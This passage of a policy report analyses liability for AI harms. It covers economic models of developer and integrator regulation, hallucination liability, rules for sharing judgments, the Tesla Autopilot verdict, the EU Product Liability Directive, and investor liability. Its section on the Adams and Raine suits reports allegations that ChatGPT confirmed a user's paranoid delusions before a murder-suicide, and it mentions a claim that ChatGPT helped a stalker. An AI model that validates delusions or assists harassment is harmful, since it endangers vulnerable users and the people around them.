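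In the paper's worked example without regulation, the companies split revenue evenly and each contributes 0.25 to safety, for a total safety level of 0.50. Each earns a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the integrator's product to reach 0.49, a level it already exceeds. For simplicity, suppose also that the revenue is still split evenly. The developer can now contribute nothing, because the integrator must then reach 0.49 alone if it wants to sell. Selling is still just worthwhile for the integrator, because its half of the revenue is 0.245 and its cost is 0.240. The developer earns 0.245 for no work, which is more than before, and safety falls to 0.49. Without the rule, a developer that contributed nothing would earn only 0.125, because the integrator would add only its usual 0.25.

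In the paper's version, the companies also choose a new revenue split once they know the rule. The developer then contributes 0.245 and takes about 88% of the revenue, the integrator makes no profit, and safety is again 0.49.

That drop is small, but it can be larger. If the companies split revenue evenly, the same formulas imply that any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 backfires, and that one just above 0.375 cuts safety by about a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, whenever both companies receive part of the revenue, some rule aimed only at the integrator will backfire. A minimum above the unregulated level cannot backfire unless it drives a company out. They also simulated 49,686 versions of a game in which the companies choose performance as well as safety, and weak rules aimed mainly at the integrator backfired in that game too.

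Regulating both companies works much better in the model. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product 1.0, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies could not reach this outcome through an unenforceable promise, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the integrator would earn more by stopping at 0.75.

Tsoy finds that rules on either the developer or its customers don't backfire, although very strict rules can drive companies out of the market. According to Tsoy, the earlier paper reached a different result because it used simplified quadratic costs and left out competition between customers and the details of bargaining.

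The formulas suggest a more specific explanation. Tsoy's travel agencies bring the AI model up to a fixed total, so they already make up for a developer that does less, and a minimum below that total changes nothing. In the other economic model, the integrator adds a fixed amount to whatever it receives, so a developer that does less ends up with a less safe product and less revenue unless a rule forces the integrator to fill the gap.

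Both of these results concern regulation and apply only partly to liability. Laufer and colleagues do not model strict liability or negligence, but strict liability for the integrator probably would not backfire in the same way, because the integrator would save money with every further accident it prevented. A negligence standard applied only to the integrator might backfire, because an integrator that just met the standard would owe nothing, and the developer could rely on the integrator to meet it.

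### Who should pay for a hallucination?

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026; first version November 2025) compares liability for the developer with liability for the "operator", a deployer such as a doctor, lawyer or architect who relies on an AI system's recommendation. A hallucination is a confident, plausible answer not based on sound information.

The developer first decides how much to invest in reliability, which nobody else can observe, and sets a price. A deployer, such as a doctor, then decides whether to buy the system. If she does, she receives a recommendation and can pay to check it, though a check does not catch every hallucination. Finally, she chooses between a safe treatment and a risky one that may harm the patient. Harm also damages her reputation, regardless of who pays the compensation.

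If the doctor is liable, she has the right incentives to check and to choose a treatment, because she bears the costs of checking and of any harm. But the developer invests nothing in reliability, because the doctor cannot see an improvement and so will not pay more for it, and because the developer owes nothing when the system is wrong.

If the developer is liable, it invests to reduce the damages it expects to pay. The doctor then has less reason to check, since only her reputation is at stake.

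Making the doctor liable therefore gives up the developer's investment in return for more careful use, mainly more checking. If she would not check because checks are too expensive or miss too much, developer liability does at least as well. She might then prescribe the risky treatment too freely, but a liable developer that expects this can set the price so high that she does not buy the system.

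In the paper's example, a risky choice is worth 4 to the person making it, but it is wrong in 30% of cases and then causes 20 in harm. In the doctor's case, she also loses 4 in reputation when the outcome is bad. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. The table applies the paper's formulas to these figures. "Reliability" is the chance that a recommendation is not a hallucination, and "net gain" is the combined profit of the doctor and the developer after paying for all harm.

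| Reliability before new investment | If the doctor is liable | Net gain | If the developer is liable | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | She checks | 0.20 | It does not sell the system | 0 |
| 50% | She checks | 1.12 | No checks; reliability rises to 63% | 0.99 |
| 80% | She checks | 2.04 | No checks; reliability rises to 89% | 2.19 |
| 90% | No checks | 2.36 | No checks; reliability rises to 98% | 2.60 |

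The better liability rule changes at a starting reliability of about 65%. Below that, hallucinations are common enough that the doctor's checks are worth more than the developer's investment, but above it the checks find little and the investment is worth more. Above about 89%, making the doctor liable achieves nothing because she still would not check. A legislature that chose a rule for today's systems might therefore need to change it later, presumably at different times for different tasks.

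In the model, developer liability is always better for less dangerous decisions. Under either rule, the doctor would follow a favourable recommendation without checking it, so only the developer's behaviour can improve.

When the doctor and the developer share the damages, a larger share for the doctor makes her more willing to check but leads the developer to invest less. The best split therefore depends on whether checking or investment matters more. De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer pay only if the doctor checked. This gives her a strong reason to check, even in some cases where checking is a waste of effort, and courts would need proof that she had checked. Once the system is reliable enough that she stops checking, the developer no longer faces liability and stops investing.

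Good checking can weaken the developer's incentive to improve reliability. When the doctor catches 80% of hallucinations, an improvement in reliability saves a liable developer only a fifth as much in damages as it would if the doctor never checked.

These results depend on the doctor being unable to observe the system's reliability. If she could, making only her liable would give both her and the developer the right incentives, because she would pay more for a more reliable system and the developer would invest to earn the higher price. This explains much of the apparent conflict with Tsoy's model, where travel agencies can see how much safety training the developer has done. In that model, the developer invests without being liable, and moving liability changes only the fee. Trustworthy public tests of reliability would make the doctor's situation more like the travel agencies' and weaken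 the case for developer liability.

### What the models leave out

None of the three models covers catastrophic harm. Tsoy explicitly excludes it and considers only lesser failures that become steadily rarer with more training data. Laufer and colleagues represent all safety concerns with a single number, and the hallucination model sets harm at one fixed amount, which the liable party can always pay.

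In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua model products such as self-driving vehicles. They include an extreme risk, with harm so large that making companies pay for all of it is impractical. They find that making companies pay more than the actual harm from ordinary accidents can discourage them from giving the AI too much autonomy. But when research could specifically reduce the extreme risk, they find that no liability rule produces the efficient amount of that research, and that regulation limiting the risk can do better.

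Insolvency would change the results on liability most. De Chiara and colleagues acknowledge that if either party could not pay damages, the best rule would be different and regulation might be necessary. A developer that could not pay would invest less in reliability, so the main advantage of developer liability would shrink. Laufer and colleagues' backfiring result does not depend on anyone paying damages, but it assumes that the threat of penalties makes every company that stays in the market comply.

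The models also make optimistic assumptions about enforcement. Tsoy assumes that regulators can audit safety perfectly. De Chiara and colleagues discuss whether a court could verify a doctor's checks, but otherwise assume that every victim receives full compensation. If victims collected only half the time, a liable developer in the table would make only half the improvement shown. Tsoy's measure of market welfare leaves out harm that the companies do not pay for. When an appendix includes that harm, more safety spending still does not always improve welfare, because companies use chatbots more when they are cheaper and safer, which can cause more accidents overall.

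None of the three models includes investors or cloud hosts, so they cannot show whether a liable investor would demand safety work or only charge more for funding. They also assume that a developer can pay for any safety work it finds profitable, which may not be true of a young company that depends on its next funding round.

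## How do the rules for sharing a judgment differ in their effects?

Most economic models of the AI supply chain assume that a liable company can pay. If a company cannot pay, the rules for sharing a judgment determine whether the victim or the other defendants bear its share of the loss. The rules therefore affect how much care each company has reason to take and how closely it watches the others.

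Suppose a court awards a victim $100 million and assigns 60% of the fault to a developer, 30% to its cloud host and 10% to a deployer. The developer can pay only $20 million of its $60 million share, leaving a $40 million shortfall. The host and the deployer can pay whatever they owe.

| Rule | Developer pays ($m) | Host pays ($m) | Deployer pays ($m) | Victim receives ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
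| Several liability | 20 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Joint liability only above 50% fault | 20 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Joint liability only above 25% fault | 20 | 70 | 10 | 100 |
| Joint liability, missing share reallocated by fault | 20 | 60 | 20 | 100 |

### Who bears the missing $40 million

Under several liability, the victim bears all of the risk that a defendant can't pay its share, and also has to find and sue every company at fault, as the law article *Drifting Towards Proportionate Liability* explains. That is a serious burden in AI supply chains, where some business relationships are private.

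A *threshold rule* makes a defendant jointly liable only if its share of the fault exceeds a set level. With a 50% threshold, only the developer is jointly liable, and because it cannot pay its share, the victim recovers no more than under several liability. With a 25% threshold, the host is jointly liable too and must cover the missing $40 million on top of its own $30 million.

Full joint liability guarantees the victim $100 million, but the defendants still have to divide the $40 million shortfall. If the shortfall stays with whichever company the victim collects from, a deployer with 10% of the fault could pay the whole judgment, recover $20 million from the developer and $30 million from the host, and still be left paying $50 million. *Reallocation* avoids this by dividing the shortfall in proportion to fault. The host has three times the deployer's fault, so it takes $30 million of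 the shortfall and the deployer takes $10 million.

These rules give the host different incentives in dealing with its customer, the developer. Suppose there is a 1% chance of such a judgment each year, and an audit of the developer would halve it. Under several liability, the audit saves the host $150,000 a year in expected damages. Under reallocation, it saves $300,000, because the host would owe twice as much. The host could save the same amount by requiring the developer to insure its full share, which would protect victims but would not by itself make the model safer.

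Threshold rules also make small differences in fault expensive. With a 25% threshold, a host with 30% of the fault pays $70 million, but it pays $24 million if its lawyers persuade the jury to shift six percentage points to the developer. A company near the threshold may therefore gain more by arguing about percentages after an accident than by taking a precaution that would have lowered its share only slightly.

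### The American patchwork

Between them, American states use all of these rules. When the American Law Institute restated the law on dividing liability in 2000, it set out five alternative "tracks" rather than choosing one. Track A is joint and several liability, and track B is several liability. Track C reallocates an insolvent defendant's share among everyone else at fault, including a careless victim. Track D uses a threshold, and track E treats different kinds of loss differently.

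Counting the victim's fault can matter a good deal. If the victim in the example had 10% of the fault and the host only 20%, the victim could claim $90 million. Under track C, the missing $40 million would be split among the host, the deployer and the victim in the ratio 2:1:1, so the victim would receive $80 million.

California follows a version of track E. Under Proposition 51, which voters approved in 1986, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills and lost earnings, but only severally liable for non-economic harm such as pain. If the $100 million consists of $40 million in economic losses and $60 million in non-economic harm, the victim can collect the whole $40 million from the host. Of the remaining $60 million, the host owes $18 million, the deployer owes $6 million, and the developer owes $36 million but has only $20 million, so the victim gets at most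 $84 million in total.

California's courts make an exception for strict product liability: companies in a single chain of distribution remain jointly liable for all the damages. If a court treated the model as a product and all three companies as part of its chain, the victim would receive the full $100 million. Whether software counts as a product can therefore affect both how much a victim collects and what the victim has to prove.

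Florida abolished joint liability for most negligence and product claims in 2006. Its juries can also assign fault to people who are not defendants, which gives every defendant a reason to blame them.

Most states have moved in the same direction, though not as far. Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2009), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, date most of these reforms to between 1985 and 1992. A 50% threshold is common, but Hawaii and Illinois chose 25%. Texas began with 10% in 1988 and raised it to 50% in 1995. An AI company that sells nationwide faces different liability for the same conduct, depending on where the harm occurs.

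### Why it can pay to settle first

Suppose the host settles with the victim before trial for $10 million, a third of its share. The settlement normally protects the host from contribution claims by the other companies, so courts need a rule for how much to deduct from what those companies owe.

A *dollar-for-dollar credit* subtracts what the host paid from the judgment, so the others owe $90 million. A *proportionate credit* subtracts the host's share of the fault, so they owe $70 million. If they are jointly liable for the remainder, the deployer must cover whatever the developer cannot. The deployer then pays $70 million under the dollar-for-dollar credit and $50 million under the proportionate one. The victim collects $100 million in total under the dollar-for-dollar credit but only $80 million under the proportionate credit, which makes the victim bear the loss from settling with the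 host for less than its share.

How strongly a dollar-for-dollar credit encourages early settlement depends on whether the claims against the companies succeed or fail together. Suppose a victim has a $100 claim against two equally responsible companies, both able to pay, with a 50% chance of beating both and a 50% chance of losing to both. Each company expects to pay $25. Under the credit, one of them can settle for $20. The victim keeps a 50% chance of winning the other $80, so the claim is now worth $60 on average instead of $50. The company that settled saves $5, while the other's expected payment rises from $25 to $40, so each company wants to settle first.

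A proportionate credit removes this advantage. After any settlement, the victim can win only $50 from the remaining company. That claim is worth $25 on average, so the victim will not accept less than $25 from the first company.

The result changes if the victim has a separate 50% chance of winning against each company, which, as in the earlier example, makes the claim worth $75 under joint liability. With a dollar-for-dollar credit, the victim would need $50 from the first company to be no worse off, but that company expects to pay only $37.50 at trial, so it refuses. Kornhauser and Revesz reached the same general conclusion in a 1994 article on settlements: joint liability encourages settlement when the victim's chances against the defendants are closely linked, and discourages it when they are independent. It could have either effect in AI cases, because some issues, such as whether a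 chatbot's advice caused an injury, are common to every defendant, while others, such as whether the host ignored signs of misuse, concern only one.

The dollar-for-dollar credit can weaken safety because what a company pays can depend more on how quickly it settles than on how careless it was. In the example, the host has three times the deployer's fault and pays a seventh as much. A host that expected to pay so little would have less reason to check its customers. California uses this credit but lets judges reject a settlement that falls far outside the company's likely share, which limits the problem but requires an extra hearing.

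The US Supreme Court chose the proportionate credit for maritime cases in 1994, in *McDermott v. AmClyde*. The buyer of a failed crane had settled with three companies for $1 million. The jury valued the loss at $2.1 million and assigned 32% of the responsibility to the crane's maker. The court held that the maker owed its 32%, about $672,000, regardless of what the other companies had paid. This rule keeps what each company pays close to its share of the fault, but the jury has to assign fault to companies that have settled and are not in court to defend themselves.

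Under several liability, the whole question largely disappears, because one company's settlement does not change what another owes.

### Divided fault in *Benavides v. Tesla*

A Florida crash shows how several liability works when the person most at fault is not a defendant. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, engaged. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

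The plaintiffs said the car should have blocked the use of Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and braked automatically for obstacles outside the lane. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, which Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) breaks down as $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo.

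McGee was not a defendant and will not pay the other 67%, according to The Express Tribune (2025). ConsumerAffairs' *Jury blames Tesla software in Florida death* reports that he had already settled with the Benavides family. Under the verdict, no one has to pay about $86 million of the loss. A 50% threshold would have produced the same result. A 25% threshold or full joint liability would have made Tesla responsible for the whole $129 million, subject to any credit for the settlement.

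The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim. Tesla alone owes all of this. The division of fault cut Tesla's compensatory damages by two-thirds, but what remains of them is less than a fifth of the $243 million total.

Paying only 33% of the loss would weaken Tesla's incentive to prevent the next crash. With the punitive award, Tesla pays almost 1.9 times the loss, which more than makes up for that. But a company can't be sure in advance that a jury will award punitive damages against it, and many careless companies never face them.

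Tesla disputes the punitive award partly because of how the jury divided fault. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Local 10's *Miami federal jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* (2025) quotes a statement in which Tesla applied the cap to its own share of the compensatory damages and put its maximum liability at about $170 million. Three times the full $129 million in compensatory damages would be $387 million, well above the jury's punitive award. On Tesla's reading, assigning fault to a driver who is not a defendant reduces punitive damages as well as compensatory damages.

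Tesla also denies that it should pay anything. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) said that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, that he was overriding the cruise control with his foot on the accelerator, and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the collision. Business groups supporting Tesla warn in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that manufacturers will drop helpful features if including one exposes them to liability for leaving out others. They add that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane could stop for hazards that are not there and cause rear-end collisions.

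That objection is weaker when applied to the camera. Mary Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, testified that competing systems from GM and Ford already monitored drivers' eyes, while Tesla's only required drivers to touch the steering wheel occasionally. Tesla replied that the plaintiffs' experts had not named a 2019 car with all the features they wanted. However, one of those features alone might still have been enough.

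Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief on 9 July asking the court to reverse the judgment, or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

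Even if the verdict survives, it will not settle how to divide fault among AI companies. Tesla trained the system, built it into the car and sold the car, so the jury only had to divide the blame between Tesla and the driver. Before the trial, Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement, much less than it was later ordered to pay, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

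### Europe's choice of joint liability

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, takes the opposite approach to Florida's. It requires member states to make companies jointly and severally liable when more than one of them is liable under the directive for the same damage. Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the harm also does not reduce a company's liability to the victim. If a European court found the car in a crash like McGee's defective, the manufacturer would owe the victims their full compensatory loss and would then have to pursue the driver. The directive does not provide for punitive damages.

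The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software however a company supplies it, including over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. If a defective component makes a finished product defective, and was built in under the product maker's control, the makers of both are liable. So if an integrator builds a medical chatbot on a developer's defective model, an injured patient can claim the whole loss from either company. Free, open-source software developed outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for the resulting defects.

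When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, a company that stores and ships the product can be liable. Distributors and some online marketplaces become liable if they do not identify a responsible company in time. These rules give victims a company to sue within the EU and importers a reason to ask foreign suppliers for evidence of safety.

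A deployer that only uses an AI system is not on this list. A hospital whose staff carelessly followed bad advice might be liable under national negligence law, but the directive would apply to it only if it took on another role, for example by substantially modifying the system or marketing it under its own name. The directive also covers only certain losses suffered by individuals, mainly death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of personal data. A business that loses money because of a faulty model has to rely on other laws.

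A company that compensates the victim can seek *recourse*, the European term for contribution, under national law. But an integrator can't recover from a small supplier of a defective software component if the integrator waived that right by contract, though the victim can still sue the supplier. This exception makes it easier for small firms to sell components and gives the integrator a strong reason to test them. It probably weakens the supplier's own reason to test them, except where the integrator checks before buying.

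Manufacturers also remain liable for some defects that appear after sale. If a developer still controls a system through updates, it can be liable for a harmful update or for failing to supply one needed for safety. Precautions after release can therefore save the developer more money than they would if liability depended only on the product's condition when first sold.

When every liable company is insolvent, the directive allows member states to use compensation schemes, and says these should preferably not rely on public money. It does not require them to create any.

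The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. A system released earlier may still come under the new rules if a later update changes it substantially. Member states must pass their own laws by the same date. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025 to replace the country's 1989 statute. If a country is late, a victim there cannot enforce the new directive directly against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

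### Fewer deaths after states limited joint liability

The best-known American study of joint liability and accidents, Carvell and colleagues (2012), found that accidental deaths fell when states restricted joint liability. In theory, restricting it could have the opposite effect, because joint liability gives solvent companies a reason to watch their partners.

They used death certificates from 1981 to 2004 to compare changes in death rates in states that adopted reforms with changes in states that had not, or had not yet. They accounted for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes in each year, each state's own long-term trend, and factors such as age, income and alcohol consumption. They excluded car crashes, which many other laws affect, and drug overdoses, which seldom lead to lawsuits. Falls, suffocation, drowning and fires made up more than half of the remaining deaths.

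After reform, the death rate from these accidents was 2.8% lower than it would otherwise have been, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9% to 4.7%. Allowing for other changes to tort law raised the estimate to 3.4%. If every state had adopted such a reform, the two estimates would mean about 1,400 and 1,700 fewer deaths a year. The effect was concentrated among young children and people aged 65 or over, and was close to zero for working-age adults.

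Several checks support the result. Death rates did not shift in the two years before a reform, and the effect grew over time, reaching 4.6% for reforms more than five years old. Deaths outside hospitals fell too, so better treatment of accident victims is an unlikely explanation. Carvell and colleagues expected no effect on car crashes or overdoses, and they found no significant one. The overdose check is weak, though, because the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a change of around 15% in either direction.

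Their explanation is that joint liability lets poorer parties rely on a rich one. If a surgeon and a hospital are both careless and the victim collects everything from the hospital, the surgeon has little financial reason to improve. After reform, the hospital owes only its own share and gains by proving the surgeon's fault. Even someone with no money may then have to produce documents or appear in court, and wanting to avoid that is a reason to be careful.

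*Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, a review of earlier research, describes an analysis of American hospital records from 1994 to 2007 that found fewer preventable complications after limits on joint liability took effect.

The paper's theory is less favourable to reform than the death rates are. According to the theory, when courts cannot judge care perfectly, the efficient amount for each careless party to pay is the harm that party *added*, given that the other was careless too. The table applies this to two equally responsible companies whose joint carelessness causes $100 million of harm.

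| Harm if only one is careless ($m) | Efficient payment by each if both are careless ($m) | Payment by each under an equal split ($m) | Care under an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 50 | Too little |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | Efficient |
| 60 | 40 | 50 | Too much |

In the top row, either company could prevent most of the harm by taking care, as when a developer's filter or a deployer's human reviewer could stop a dangerous answer. Their precautions are substitutes, and each company should pay $80 million, the amount of harm it could have prevented alone. An equal split charges each only $50 million. In the bottom row, one company's carelessness is enough to cause most of the harm, as when several mechanics maintain the same aircraft. Joint liability works badly in all three rows if the victim always collects from the richer company. That company then pays $100 million and takes too much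 care, while the poorer one pays nothing and takes too little.

Many AI safeguards probably belong in the top row, since companies often add filters and human review to catch what another company has missed. Several liability would then leave both companies paying too little for their carelessness. Joint liability would put more pressure on the richer company, which helps if it can also reduce the risk most cheaply. Carvell and colleagues themselves expect more accidents after reform in such cases. *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety* makes a similar distinction for construction, where joint liability suits a main contractor who can supervise subcontractors and proportionate liability suits parties who act independently.

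The result also calls for caution because the study observed fewer deaths but did not observe anyone taking more care. It grouped modest thresholds with the complete abolition of joint liability, and did not separate cases with an insolvent defendant, where the argument for joint liability is strongest. Carvell and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research found no significant effect, and attribute the difference mainly to treating overdoses separately and to the state trends.

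Their results do not show that less liability is safer in general. Another common reform reduced what defendants paid by subtracting any money the victim had already received from insurers. Accidental deaths rose by about 4.4% after those reforms, enough to offset the gain from limiting joint liability. This suggests that limits on joint liability helped by exposing people who had previously paid nothing to liability, not by lowering liability overall.

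In an AI supply chain, those people would most likely work at small integrators and deployers that expect victims to sue a wealthy laboratory. Several liability might make a clinic check a chatbot's advice more carefully, but it would also reduce the damages the laboratory would owe for releasing a model it knew such clinics would struggle to check.

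## Can investors be made to pay, and does that change what they fund?

Investors in an AI company are normally not liable for injuries its products cause, and no court seems to have made a purely financial investor pay for such an injury yet. Claimants have begun to test this protection. Two suits over deaths linked to ChatGPT listed unnamed investors as defendants, and one also named Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor.

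### Why a passive shareholder is normally safe

In the earlier hospital example, limited liability means the developer's shareholders would lose their $30 million company but owe nothing towards the other $70 million of harm.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) summarises several of economists' arguments for limited liability. Shareholders who cannot lose more than they invested spend less on watching managers, and they can safely spread their savings over many companies. Without that limit, someone with shares in 500 companies would have to worry about a disaster at any of them. The arguments are weaker when one company owns another, because a parent company already supervises its subsidiary. That helps explain why courts sometimes make parent companies pay but not individual shareholders.

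A claimant can try to get around the protection in three ways. One is *piercing the corporate veil*, in which a court disregards the company's separate legal existence and treats its debts as the owner's. American courts do this rarely, and mainly when an owner has abused the company, for example by mixing its money with their own or draining its accounts to avoid paying a claim. A fund with a 5% stake in a properly run laboratory faces little risk of this.

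An investor can also be liable for its own conduct if it took a direct part in the harmful decision. The leading American case is *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), which concerned Superfund, the federal law on cleaning up toxic sites. Hopkins (1999), in *United States v. Bestfoods*, describes how some courts had made parent companies pay for a subsidiary's pollution because they were generally involved in its business. According to FindLaw's *Supreme Court Issues Major Decision Limiting Liability of Corporate Parents Under CERCLA*, some judges had required only a vague "authority to control" waste decisions. The Supreme Court rejected that approach. Unless a court pierces the corporate veil, a parent is liable only if it helped to operate the polluting facility itself.

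If the distinction in *Bestfoods* were applied to AI, an investor who elected a laboratory's director or reviewed its budget would be exercising ordinary ownership, but one who ordered it to skip a safety test would be participating in its operations. The comparison is loose because *Bestfoods* interprets a statute that defines who must pay for a polluted site, whereas an injured ChatGPT user would have to show that the investor owed a duty of care and breached it.

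The third route is *aiding and abetting*, or knowingly giving substantial help to another's wrongful act. *Environmental Management and the Financial Community* reports that in *O'Neil v. Q.L.C.R.I.* (1990), a federal court in Rhode Island accepted that a lender sufficiently involved with a polluting borrower could be liable for aiding and abetting. Money can be substantial help, but most investors do not know of a specific wrong when they provide it. In the *Garcia* case, the judge let an aiding and abetting claim proceed against Google, which held a convertible note in Character.AI. The plaintiff's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project say they alleged both significant assistance and actual knowledge of the harm.

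Liability for participation or for aiding and abetting depends on what the investor did or knew, which gives a cautious investor a reason to do and know less. A fund that commissions a safety audit, reads a bad result and invests anyway has created evidence against itself. This makes it easier to sue than a fund that never asked about safety, even if both contributed equally to getting the model built.

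### Three kinds of backer

A venture fund usually buys a minority stake and may take a seat on the board. Its partners hear about budgets, launch dates and major risks, and they can refuse to join the next funding round, but they seldom test a model themselves. The fund's legal exposure comes mostly from what its people do on the board. A partner who presses for an early launch is easier to connect to the harm than one who only hears about the launch.

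A lender earns a fixed return, so it gains nothing extra when a risky launch succeeds. It can write conditions into the loan and demand repayment if the borrower breaks them. This power is greatest when the borrower is short of money and cannot easily find another lender, which is also when the borrower has the least to lose from an accident.

A strategic backer provides money, but it may also supply technology, sell the finished product or approve its release, and it may know nearly as much about a model's safety as the developer does. The case against Microsoft involves a backer of this kind. A court could hold such a backer liable for its work on the product even if it owned no shares, so a ruling against it would be weak evidence that ordinary shareholders could be held liable too.

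### What Suzanne Adams's estate alleges

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. He had talked to ChatGPT for months. Lawyers for Adams's estate say the chatbot confirmed his delusions that people, including his mother, were spying on him and trying to kill him.

The estate sued in a California state court in December 2025. Its claims against OpenAI include product liability, negligence and wrongful death (Insurance Journal, 2025). *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports the estate's allegations that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to launch a day before Google, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overrode safety objections.

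The estate's central allegation against Microsoft is that it approved the 2024 release of GPT-4o knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* reports the claim that Microsoft reviewed the model and signed off on it. The estate also alleges that Microsoft helped bring GPT-4o to market and profited from it.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, its published account of the model's safety work, gives the claim some support. Insurance Journal notes that OpenAI credits Microsoft's Bing and safety teams there "for their partnership on safe deployment". That is evidence that Microsoft was involved, but it does not show that it knew of any shortcut or could have stopped the release. The estate would also have to show that fuller testing would have changed how the chatbot treated a user like Soelberg. The allegation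 that Microsoft profited is the weakest part of the claim, because every shareholder hopes to profit and limited liability protects those who do.

The estate is also suing 20 unnamed OpenAI employees and investors. California lets a plaintiff sue unknown people under placeholder names and identify them later, so some of these investors may not know they are being sued.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, use the same device. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* in *Raine v. OpenAI* lists ten unnamed investors who allegedly "directed or pressured" OpenAI to release GPT-4o faster, knowing that this would mean shortening testing and overruling staff who wanted a delay. The claim therefore relies on the investors' participation rather than on their owning shares. Because nearly every investor wants a quick launch, the parents would need messages or minutes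 showing that an investor pushed for more than that. An investor who urged a May release without knowing about the tests would have a good defence.

Neither case seems to have produced a ruling on these claims. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped twelve ChatGPT cases, including *Adams* and *Raine*, over the objections of the plaintiffs in both. It paused all twelve until a new judge took charge, and barred further argument until then about whether the complaints were legally sufficient. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* reports that California's Judicial Council then ordered the coordination, with San Francisco as the venue. Soelberg's estate has separately sued OpenAI companies and Altman in federal court. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that a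 judge refused to pause that suit in April 2026, but the decision concerned the overlap between the state and federal cases, not investors.

Later claimants have mostly left investors out. Edelson PC (2026), the law firm behind *Adams* and *Raine*, sued only OpenAI and Altman over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026) on behalf of a woman who says ChatGPT helped a stalker names OpenAI companies and Altman, as does the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued five leading AI developers or their affiliates, seeking a court order to change their conduct. The complaint in that suit, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), names no purely financial investor.

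This is probably because these claimants do not need investors' money. OpenAI can pay a large judgment, and each extra defendant brings another team of lawyers. Investors would be more attractive targets if the developer were too small to pay.

### Making every shareholder pay a share

The law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed a much broader rule in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991). It would end limited liability for injuries to outsiders but keep it for ordinary business debts. A bank can charge a thinly funded company more interest or refuse to lend, but a pedestrian hit by the company's truck has no chance to bargain beforehand.

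Under their rule, each shareholder would owe a percentage of the unpaid damages equal to the percentage of the company they owned. If the developer in the hospital example left $70 million unpaid, an investor with 1% of the shares would owe $700,000 and one with 20% would owe $14 million. Nobody would have to pay a bankrupt shareholder's portion. Joint and several liability, by contrast, could leave a rich investor with 1% of the shares owing the entire $70 million, so rich people would avoid such shares or investigate the other shareholders.

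The $1.0 million retraining was not worthwhile for the developer under limited liability, but it would now pay for itself because it would also reduce what the shareholders expected to owe. An investor with 1% would gain only $5,000 after paying a share of the cost, far too little to justify inspecting the company. Hansmann and Kraakman relied instead on the share price. If buyers expect to be held liable, they pay less for shares in a careless company, which gives its managers a reason to take care. But this works only if buyers can tell which companies are careless.

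Critics of Hansmann and Kraakman mostly doubted that the money could be collected from shareholders. Joseph Grundfest's *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability* (1992) argued that shares in dangerous companies would move to investors whom American courts could not reach, because these investors could ignore the liability and would pay more for the shares. Janet Cooper Alexander's *Unlimited Shareholder Liability Through a Procedural Lens* (1992) pointed out that a state court often has no power over shareholders who live elsewhere and have never dealt with that state. Shareholders could also sell when trouble appeared. Hansmann and Kraakman had anticipated that problem and proposed holding liable whoever owned the shares when managers first learned that claims were very likely, if that happened before the lawsuits were filed.

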